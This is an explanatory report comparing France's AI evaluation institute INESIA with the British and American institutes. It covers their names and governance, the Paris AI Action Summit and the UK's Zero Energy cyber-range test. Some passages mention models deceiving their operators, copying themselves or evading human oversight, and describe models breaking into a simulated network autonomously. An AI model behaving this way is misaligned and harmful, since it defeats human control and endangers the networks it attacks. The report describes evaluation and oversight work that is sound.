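# INESIA's focus on security, compared with the UK and US AI institutes

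## How France designed INESIA, and why its name says "evaluation and security"

INESIA (Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle) is France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. The French government announced it on 31 January 2025, ten days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. It groups four existing public bodies and is steered by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the Prime Minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), in the economy ministry.

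Most institutions of this kind were first called "AI safety institutes". They evaluate AI models through structured tests of what a model can do, how reliably it does it and how it fails. They focus on frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, and on severe harms such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. They also develop testing methods and advise their governments. Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one at about the same time. Both countries dropped "safety" from the names in 2025. The French name has included *sécurité* from the start, so either France made the same change of direction earlier or its officials simply chose an ordinary French word.

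At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, France, the European Union and several other countries adopted the Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The declaration encouraged its signatories to create AI safety institutes or similar bodies that would cooperate with each other. It was a political text, so France had no legal duty to found an institute and could choose its form. *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), an article by Campus France, the state agency that promotes French higher education abroad, reports that the government presented INESIA as in line with the declaration's priorities.

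### Earlier French proposals

By then the idea of a French evaluation body was nearly two years old. The Paris think tank Institut Montaigne had made the case for one in April 2023 in *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* ("Investing in safe and trustworthy AI"), whose subtitle called such AI a European imperative and a French opportunity. Milo Rignell, the think tank's expert on digital technology, returned to the subject in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* (2024). Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced institutes at the end of 2023, and Rignell considered France late.

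He proposed that France open an AI evaluation centre in 2024 by bringing together its existing teams, and that the centre then grow into a statutory authority. The authority's main job would be to assess the performance and risks of the most advanced AI and to help companies manage those risks. He argued for starting with tests because they are useful whatever the law looks like. In a country without strict rules, they provide a minimum safeguard because the authorities can step in when they find a risk unacceptable. Test results also help governments that do have rules revise them as fast as the technology changes.

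In January 2024, the CSNP, France's advisory commission on digital and postal affairs, recommended an independent national authority for AI (CSNP, 2024). That year, Inria (the national computer science institute) and LNE (the national metrology and testing laboratory) also planned a joint evaluation centre.

INESIA looks much like Rignell's evaluation centre, and it also pools existing teams. Its members include Inria and LNE. But the government announced no equivalent of the independent authority that he and the commission wanted.

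### What the government set up

The SGDSN and the DGE lead INESIA, according to two accounts from early 2025. One is from LNE (2025), a member of INESIA, and the other is from InDiplomacy, whose article credits the French foreign ministry. The SGDSN, a defence secretariat, coordinates ministries on defence and security matters. It prepares the President's defence councils, controls arms exports, protects state secrets and watches for foreign interference online. The DGE, a department of the economy ministry, handles policy towards business. This is an unusual pairing for a testing institute, and much of the argument about INESIA's purpose is about how much weight to give each body.

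Only one of INESIA's four members, the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, works mainly on security. Inria does research, and PEReN is the state's centre of expertise for digital regulation. LNE has worked on AI measurement for more than fifteen years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics.

The government published INESIA's missions on 6 February 2025 in *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* ("Making France an AI power"), a plan by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle. LNE's English page also lists missions, in a different order and with different wording.

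| French wording in the plan | Translation | English wording on the page of LNE |
|---|---|---|
| analyse des risques systémiques dans le champ de la sécurité nationale | analysis of systemic risks in the field of national security | securing advanced models |
| soutien à la mise en œuvre de la régulation de l'IA | support for putting AI regulation into practice | regulation support |
| évaluation de la performance et de la sûreté de fonctionnement des modèles d'IA | evaluation of the performance and dependability of AI models | evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models |

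The two missions in the top row are matched only because the others already have counterparts. Analyzing systemic risks to national security means studying what AI could do to the country, while securing advanced models means protecting the models, for example from theft or tampering, or perhaps making them safer to use. The English version of this mission doesn't mention the nation, although LNE does mention national security in its introduction.

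The government brought the four bodies together as INESIA without creating a new legal structure, Campus France reported. The institute therefore cannot hire, sign contracts or hold a budget in its own name, and has to work through its members. LNE says that France 2030, the state's five-year, €54 billion investment plan, supports INESIA, but does not give an amount.

On 18 March 2025, Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, appeared before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee. Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, asked what means INESIA would have and whether it might end up a small observatory, too weak to matter against the information warfare of great powers. Chappaz named no budget or headcount. She said the government had taken a pragmatic approach by pooling the strengths of existing institutes, including Inria, and so avoided an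 extra structure and its cost (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2025). This is the plainest reason any official gave for INESIA's form, and it is unrelated to safety or security.

The missions also give INESIA no power over AI developers, such as the power to demand access to a model, fine a company or stop a release. INESIA can support the regulators who apply the EU's AI Act, but those regulators are responsible for enforcement, and France had not yet chosen them in March 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 55* (2025) records Chappaz telling the defence committee on 26 March that the government would name the supervisory authorities by August.

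### A French word that covers both ideas

In English-language AI policy, "safety" and "security" have come to mean different things. Safety means preventing harm from an AI system, intended or not, including accidents and loss of control. Security means protection against hostile actors: attacks on AI systems, attacks made with them, and threats to the state.

The French word *sécurité* can mean safety, as in *sécurité routière* (road safety), or security, as in *sécurité nationale* (national security). The meaning of a related word, *sûreté*, also varies by field. Nuclear engineers use it to mean the prevention of accidents, while in aviation it means protection against attack. The SGDSN's *Rapport d'activité 2024* uses the aviation sense in a passage that puts airport *sûreté* next to the risk from explosives. Canada, which has to name its institutions in both languages, calls its AI Safety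 Institute the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*. Following that precedent, a translator could accurately describe INESIA in English as an institute for AI evaluation and safety.

English descriptions of INESIA vary between "security" and "safety". One Campus France article describes an institute for "the assessment of the security" of AI and also one dedicated to "the evaluation and safety of AI". The same article says INESIA and its foreign partners promote "security, inclusiveness and trust", while LNE's page translates what is evidently the same phrase as "safety, inclusivity and trust".

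The French government's own usage suggests that it meant *sécurité* broadly, even though it could have chosen *sûreté*, as Institut Montaigne had a year earlier when it wrote of *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA*. Chappaz told the foreign affairs committee that INESIA's members could assess the security of models, "notamment régalienne", meaning in particular the security of the state's sovereign functions, such as defence and policing. The qualifier would be redundant if *sécurité* already meant national security.

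INESIA's mission list includes *sûreté de fonctionnement*, an engineering term usually translated as dependability. A system is dependable when people can rely on it to keep working without dangerous failures. INESIA's remit therefore covers accidental harm, even though the word "safety" is missing from its name. Dependability is still much narrower than safety as the British and American institutes first understood it. It would be odd to classify a model escaping human control as a dependability problem, and the missions do not mention loss of control.

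### The case for national security

INESIA's name is weak evidence of a focus on security, but the choice of the SGDSN to help steer it is stronger. ANSSI, one of INESIA's four members, is also the SGDSN's largest service, with 696 staff at the end of 2024, according to the SGDSN. Campus France quotes the announcement as presenting an institute for the evaluation and safety of AI, "thus guaranteeing national security in this field", and the February plan made that a mission.

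The SGDSN's activity report gives some idea of how it thinks about AI. Agnès Romatet-Espagne, its director for international, strategic and technological affairs, grouped generative AI with quantum technologies, biotechnology and small nuclear reactors. All are dual-use, meaning that they have civilian and military applications, and all raise questions about proliferation. She said her directorate aimed to help provide a framework for such technologies without slowing them down, and to keep foreign competitors from capturing French know-how. This security outlook treats AI as an asset to guard as much as a hazard to contain, which leaves plenty of room for the economy ministry to play a part.

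The members' work visibly overlapped on cybersecurity. A week after INESIA's launch, ANSSI presented a paper on building trust in AI through a cyber-risk approach, which Inria, LNE and PEReN co-signed. The data protection authority, the defence ministry's AI agency and 19 international partners also signed it, so the paper is poor evidence of an INESIA programme, though it gives a decent indication of what the four members could readily agree on.

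Chappaz's appearance before the defence committee in the spring of 2025 shows that the government was treating AI as a national security question, but it cannot show why the government had designed INESIA as it did two months earlier. The hearing was about an update of France's 2022 strategic review, and she listed the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE among the administrations taking part in the work. She called AI a catalyst of power and warned of poisoned training data, dependence on foreign technology and deepfakes that imitate diplomatic messages. She added that ANSSI had recorded 15% more cyberattacks in 2024. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the hearing, she never mentioned INESIA.

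Eight days earlier, she had given the foreign affairs committee a fuller description of INESIA, which mixed security with other work. According to the Assemblée nationale, she said that INESIA's members could assess the security and transparency of models, check whether they comply with the AI Act, and support the people who evaluate how well products on the market perform. Only the first of these tasks is even partly a matter for a defence secretariat.

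Seen from Paris, national security was also already part of the safety institute model when France created INESIA. In January 2024, a year earlier and before either Britain or the United States had renamed its institute, Rignell described the two countries' approach as centred on evaluating what frontier AI might do to the national security of states.

### The case for competitiveness

The economic reading rests partly on the DGE's role as co-lead and on Chappaz's post, which was attached to the economy minister, but mostly on the February plan. François Bayrou, then Prime Minister, opened his preface to the plan with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had startled the industry in late January. He wrote that France and Europe could not let themselves fall behind and that investment remained the priority. He mentioned INESIA near the end, as a means of creating trust, among ways of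 "taming" AI that also included schooling and a role for trade unions.

He called it a first in Europe. That can be true only if "Europe" means the European Union, because the British institute was more than a year older.

In the plan, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle set four priorities for France 2030 funding: computing infrastructure, talent, faster uptake of AI, and the means to build trustworthy AI. INESIA belongs to the last of these. The reasoning is that AI will bring growth only if people use it, and people will not adopt a system they distrust in a hospital or a factory. According to the plan, AI could raise productivity by 10% to 35% by 2030, depending on the sector. Chappaz also linked trust to use when she launched the institute, saying it would help people "use AI in confidence", as InDiplomacy reported. The economy ministry, as quoted by Campus France,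 wanted tools to guarantee AI's security "in order to support its development" and to provide a framework for its use in medicine, education, industry and information. LNE called INESIA a decisive step towards placing France among the world leaders in AI.

This is a strong record of stated motives, stronger than the one for national security, but it has two weaknesses. First, the plan lists nearly everything the government was doing about AI, from data centres to public debates in cafés, so inclusion in it is weak evidence of what drove the design of any one item. INESIA gets a single box and a few lines around it in a main text of 26 pages, while sites, electricity and chips for AI get about five pages. Second, competitiveness alone does not explain the SGDSN's involvement. A government that wanted only a quality mark for French AI could have left the work to the economy ministry and LNE.

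Officials gave public trust, national security, help for regulators, and thrift as reasons, without ranking them. Neither Chappaz, in her answer to D'Intorni, nor the government, in the plan, explained why the name includes *sécurité*. The idea that France chose the word to distance itself from "safety" is an inference. So is the idea that the SGDSN outranks the DGE, which rests on official accounts tending to list the SGDSN first. The design is at least as consistent with a compromise between two departments as with a doctrine.

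The way the French presented INESIA abroad is even harder to reconcile with a clean break from the safety institutes. LNE wrote that by creating INESIA, France was joining the network of ten AI Safety Institutes. Chappaz also placed it among those institutes when speaking to the foreign affairs committee. The government's plan does the same, leaving "safety institutes" in English. The plan lists the other members twice in a row, once with the United States and once without, apparently because of an editing error. "Joining" overstates the change, since France was one of the network's initial members in November 2024, before it had an institute. The ministry's phrase, that INESIA would let France "play a full role" there, is more accurate. France was already contributing to the network's joint tests, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led. InDiplomacy reported that France supplied data for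 cybersecurity evaluations.

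## The Paris summit's turn from frontier risk to investment and adoption

Ten days after announcing INESIA, the French government opened the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris. France and India co-chaired the meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series, after the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain led in May 2024. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people representing 30 countries, while Paris drew more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries.

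The Paris summit offered some signs that France might be replacing safety with security, mostly at a cybersecurity exercise away from the main venue. The summit itself focused much more on investment and getting people to use AI.

### Severe risks in the three final texts

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including France, the United States and China, endorsed a declaration about frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributes such harm to misuse and to "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that do not do what people want.

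Six months later, ministers from 27 countries, again including France, were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They gave two examples of "severe risks". A model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

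The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) mentions neither the thresholds nor the risks they were meant to measure. Its six priorities are access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, work, sustainability and international cooperation. In one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", the signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". Disinformation is the only danger that paragraph names. The statement does not use the words "frontier", "severe" or "catastrophic", or mention the AI safety institutes, whose "unique role" the ministers had affirmed at Seoul.

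The Seoul ministers had only stated an ambition about thresholds, so nobody broke a firm promise in Paris. Still, many of the Paris statement's signatories, which included 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, had also signed the Seoul statement.

The programme covered risk a little more than the statement did. It had five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Risk fell mainly under the trust track, which Guillaume Poupard, a former head of ANSSI, led for the organisers. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers promised work on AI's effect on cybersecurity and on "serious risks that could result from malicious use". The track's description presents severe harm as a security problem caused by hostile people and does not mention loss of control.

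### Why the organisers widened the agenda

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, gave inclusion as her main reason. People consulted around the world had told the organisers that they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. According to the press kit, only seven countries took part in the major international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. Bouverot also wanted to demystify the technology, "in a shift from science fiction to reality". She used that phrase to introduce a week of public demonstrations, although out of context it can sound like a jibe at people who worry about catastrophe.

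Macron's preface to the press kit was more national in tone. He called the future of AI a political issue, "one of sovereignty and strategic independence", and wanted France and Europe to back their researchers and companies so they could lead.

Bouverot gave a reason to invite more countries and Macron gave a reason to build more in France, but neither reason required the organisers to drop frontier risk. The press kit contains a more directly relevant argument, that Bletchley had started work on a scientific consensus about AI and it was now time for technical solutions and common standards. On this view, Paris was the next stage of the project begun at Bletchley.

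### The 109 billion euros

Macron announced the figure that most people remembered from the Paris summit, 109 billion euros of private investment, French and foreign, and mentioned data centres first. The French government's information site, Vie publique, reproduces his speech.

The 109 billion euro total combined quite different kinds of plans. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield intended to spend 20 billion euros, and financing from the United Arab Emirates might reach 50 billion in the coming years, including money for a one-gigawatt data centre, according to Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros*. If the Emirati financing reached 50 billion, these two pledges would make up nearly two-thirds of the total. The 109 billion was pledged investment, not a budget that a body like INESIA could draw on.

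Some investors have followed up. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, formed a joint venture with the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral AI and the chipmaker Nvidia to build a large AI campus in France, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI and NVIDIA launch joint venture*. Euronext's *Major investment pledges* reports that Brookfield later raised its plan to 30 billion euros. Chang (2026), in *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, reported another round of pledges at the Choose France investment summit, with a total close enough to Macron's to be confused with it. Officials and investors warned that power grid limits and slow permits could delay delivery.

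France used its electricity supply as a selling point. Macron answered Donald Trump's "drill baby, drill" with "plug baby, plug", and the press kit advertised a power supply that was 93% low-carbon in 2023. The organisers also wrote that AI's energy use was on an unsustainable path, especially where it relied on fossil fuels. The summit was the first in the series to discuss energy, and the signatories welcomed an observatory on the subject with the International Energy Agency.

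Summit participants supported a network of observatories to track how AI affects jobs. A group of founding members also launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI to pay for shared data, open tools and technical help, so that countries and smaller organisations would depend less on a few large companies. Poorer countries had reason to care more about these concrete projects than about thresholds for frontier models.

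### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The Law Gazette reported that the American government gave no official reason for not signing the summit's statement. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The summit's turn away from safety was not an obstacle, since Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, as quoted by Shivaram (2025) for the American broadcaster NPR.

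Vance did talk about security, in the sense of threats from hostile states. He said that buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", the German broadcaster DW reported.

A British government spokesperson gave a different reason for not signing, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation almost word for word in a letter to a fellow peer. She added that Britain had signed summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

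Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found this unconvincing and told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington, saying, "This isn't about the US."

The British complaint has some substance, though. A note at the top of the Paris statement limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", which explains why it leaves out military matters. But the earlier texts covered cyberattacks or biological weapons under the same approach, and the Paris text covers neither. Britain never specified which "harder questions" it meant.

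Britain refused to sign a French-led text because it did not address national security enough, and within days put "security" into the name of its own institute. The claim that France moved from safety to security is therefore too simple an account of that week.

### ANSSI's exercise at Campus Cyber

France's most substantial work on security that week was a crisis exercise that ANSSI ran on 11 February at Campus Cyber, a centre for the French cybersecurity industry. ANSSI held it because it thought that AI and cybersecurity specialists worked together too little. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) counts more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities and over 70 companies, plus 50 facilitators and observers. An annex, ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, gives 250 participants, probably because it includes the facilitators and observers.

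The organisers mixed people from different professions in each crisis room. Two facilitators, an expert in crisis management and an expert in AI security, revealed the scenario in stages and asked the group questions. In the first part, opportunistic attackers exploited a flaw in an open-source model to make an office assistant leak data. In the second, a hostile state poisoned an airport's video surveillance data to compromise a critical AI control system.

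Many of the lessons were ordinary cybersecurity. ANSSI stressed that an AI system is first an information system and needs the usual protections before any special ones. The lessons included disconnecting a compromised machine from the internet but leaving it powered on, so that investigators can recover the evidence, and keeping manual procedures ready for critical work.

Repairing a model proved harder, because retraining is expensive and an update can disrupt the changes that customers have made to their own copies. Participants suggested temporarily replacing the model, adjusting some of its parameters or strengthening the filters around it. They also wanted security evaluations and certification based on common standards, which is close to INESIA's work.

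ANSSI took the scenarios from its guidance on AI and cyber risk, which INESIA's other three members had co-signed. Under the guidance's risk-based method, an organisation studies the threats to its particular AI systems, identifies which critical activities depend on them, and matches its protection to the risk. Foreign partners also signed the guidance, so it may be the cybersecurity agreement that Twycross said Britain had signed, although she did not name the document.

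The participants' concerns included "loss of control", but in a more modest sense than at Seoul. They meant that an organisation might carelessly hand critical functions to AI and lose control of them. The exercise did not include a model that deceives its overseers.

### The critics and the defence

In mid-2024, more than six months before the summit, *Introduction to French AI Policy* warned that the meeting might lose much of its safety focus because none of the organisers seemed to think that AI could pose a catastrophic risk in the coming years. The post's writer had been working with the French government on AI governance since that January. Bouverot had co-chaired a government committee on generative AI whose report, according to the post, compared fears about AI to old fears about electricity and trains. Her own concerns were bias, discrimination and concentrated power.

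The writer was confident about the facts but less sure of the interpretation, and thought a shortage of prominent French voices on the other side was more to blame than any hostility to safety arguments. The post lists Poupard's track as "AI security and safety", but by February it was called "Trusted AI".

After the summit, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had urged countries not to sign the statement, which it considered vague and unambitious. In her CSIS commentary, Laura Caroli found that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That overstates the change, given the summit's trust track and the statement's paragraph on safety. Her stronger evidence is that many companies had produced the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, but none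 presented them in Paris.

Safety was discussed more actively at the side events, some of which dealt with loss of human control over AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio attended many of them to discuss the first International AI Safety Report, which he had coordinated. The report came out shortly before the summit, as the Seoul ministers had hoped.

The organisers had made most of their defence in advance, writing in the press kit that "no subject will be avoided" and listing the safety of models among the subjects. This answers the charge that they ignored safety, but not the Future of Life Institute's complaint about the statement, because a promise of common standards would do little to reassure someone worried about frontier models if the final text has none for them. Macron rejected the idea that investment meant doing without rules. "We need these rules for AI to move forward,"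 he told the summit.

Others welcomed the shift away from the earlier focus on safety. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green did so in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, although their title shows they were disappointed on other grounds. A commentary on the website of eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, called the summit a success and listed the end of "Bletchley's AI risk focus" among its results.

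### INESIA and the summit calendar

The timing of INESIA's launch suggests that the government wanted an institute to show its guests. It published the institute's missions on the first day of the week of summit events. But neither the press kit nor the final statement mentions INESIA, and Campus France's account of the launch connects it to the Seoul Declaration. Any link between the Paris agenda and INESIA's design is therefore an inference.

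Inria and LNE's planned evaluation centre also predated the summit programme. The government announced the centre in May 2024, at the same time as the Seoul meeting, though France had known since November 2023 that it would host a summit. An agenda built on investment and adoption could help explain why the economy ministry's DGE helps to steer INESIA, but not why a defence secretariat does so too.

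## How the UK and US institutes dropped the word safety

On 14 February 2025, Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its AI Safety Institute. In June, the US Commerce Department announced a new name for the American institute that dropped "safety" and added "standards" and "innovation". France had already chosen *sécurité* for INESIA, which it announced two weeks before the British change.

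### Britain's plan in 2023

UK AISI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, do research on safety, and help companies, governments and the public share information. The paper explicitly included both safety and security in the institute's scope, fifteen months before the institute changed its name.

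DSIT expected the first evaluations to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** how much a system could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run a disinformation campaign.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological harm, loss of privacy, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how well a system's safeguards hold up when testers attack them.
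- **Loss of control:** whether a system can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

The institute had no more power over developers than INESIA has. DSIT wrote that the institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not certify any system as "safe". Companies would share information voluntarily. The case for a state body was that companies did most testing internally, where nobody else could verify the results, and that national security tests needed secret knowledge that only governments hold. DSIT also expected safer AI to lead to wider adoption, and French ministers made the same link between trust and use in 2025.

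### The renaming in Munich

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks the name was meant to reflect: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle gave further reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

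The government added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on issues such as AI-generated images of child abuse. It also promised closer work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's counterpart to ANSSI.

The renamed UK institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with those matters through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, which concerns safe and responsible adoption. The 2023 plan had included bias, but freedom of speech was not among the four evaluation areas, so there was little to drop. Mentioning it seems intended more to reassure people who associated AI safety with censorship.

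The UK institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept loss of control, a safety risk, in its remit. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament that assigned the institute this work, Kyle (2025) said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not afford to ignore this.

The comparison below pairs the research areas that the AI Security Institute listed on its website in mid-2026 with its older list, to show what the institute kept. The pairing is approximate because the institute did not present the newer list as a revision of the older one.

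| Evaluation area in 2023 | Closest research areas in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse |
| Societal impacts | Human influence; societal resilience |
| System safety and security | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | Alignment; control; autonomy |

Alignment research studies how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and control research studies how people can oversee systems that do not. The autonomy work includes tests of whether a model can copy itself or evade attempts to control it. Three of the seven areas deal with loss of control. Some of the societal work also continued, with research on how AI might influence people's views, but the list no longer includes bias and discrimination.

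The institute was still discussing safety in November 2026. It said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, wanted a G-20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit.

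### Money, staff and a new parent department

UK AISI had £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year. DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, which it considered enough to maintain current operations. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In the same announcement the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of leading the world in "AI safety and security", so ministers were still using the word "safety".

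The institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. By late November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

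The UK government broke up DSIT in July 2026 and gave responsibility for UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI Security Institute's page on the main government website confirms the move, but the institute's own website still named DSIT as its department in late November.

The move to the Cabinet Office puts the UK institute at the centre of government, as the SGDSN's role does for INESIA, but the reason was different. The government moved responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services at the same time, and justified the whole transfer by the need to speed up adoption. The Cabinet Office is also a general coordinating department, whereas the SGDSN is a defence secretariat.

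### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. It used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research.

The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Without human help, a model had to find its own way in, chain many steps together and recover from failures.

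Testers ran three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure used in headlines. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

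Models have improved quickly. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed even the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the result. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test cannot show whether a model would escape detection. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended, so they in effect began as an attacker with a foothold in the network, though without login credentials. The institute plans to test entry from outside separately in the next version.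 Despite these limits, it considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

OpenAI voluntarily gave the institute access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the institute tested it between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November. It had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale, and the institute said its results supported the rating. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards for the riskier kinds of cyber help and extra vetting for users who wanted more. The institute's findings became public two weeks after OpenAI's document.

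Zero Energy is a security test, since it measures what an attacker could do with the model. But a model that can break into a network on its own, given only a general goal, also worries people concerned about loss of control. This overlap is one reason a testing institute can change its name and keep much of its work the same.

### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the American institute in 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and has no general power to regulate AI. Like its British counterpart, the institute relied on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums giving it access to new models so it could suggest improvements before release, according to the news report *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety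 Institute*.

On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

Lutnick's main reason was hostility to regulation. MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology, reported him saying that national security had for too long served as a "guise" for "censorship and regulations". This is almost the reverse of the British argument, in which Kyle presented national security as the institute's purpose. Lutnick did keep a security role for CAISI, which would ensure that commercial systems remained secure by national standards.

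The remit has four main parts:

- **Risk:** CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).
- **Foreign models:** it is to investigate "malign foreign influence" that might come from using adversaries' AI.
- **Regulation abroad:** it is to represent American interests against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome.
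- **Standards:** it is to help ensure that the United States dominates international AI standards.

The examples of demonstrable risk don't include loss of control. The list begins with "such as", so it doesn't rule out work on that risk, but "demonstrable" favours harms that testers can already measure over those that more capable systems might cause later. The last two tasks are trade policy, and the British mandate includes nothing similar.

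The centre's place in government changed less. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency and be industry's main federal contact for testing commercial AI systems and doing joint research on them. In June 2026, Budd (2026), a Republican senator who supported the centre, wrote in a letter about it that the ability to evaluate and understand frontier AI would become more critical as industry adopted the technology. He sent copies to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security and to the director of the National Security Agency.

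Budd's letter also cites CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which NIST announced on 30 September 2025 under a title reporting "shortcomings and risks". Evaluating a Chinese developer's models fits Lutnick's instruction to look into adversaries' AI. Kyle gave UK AISI a broader instruction, to test models from any country.

### The network's new name

The international network of AI safety institutes also gave up the word. Its members renamed it around measurement and evaluation science.

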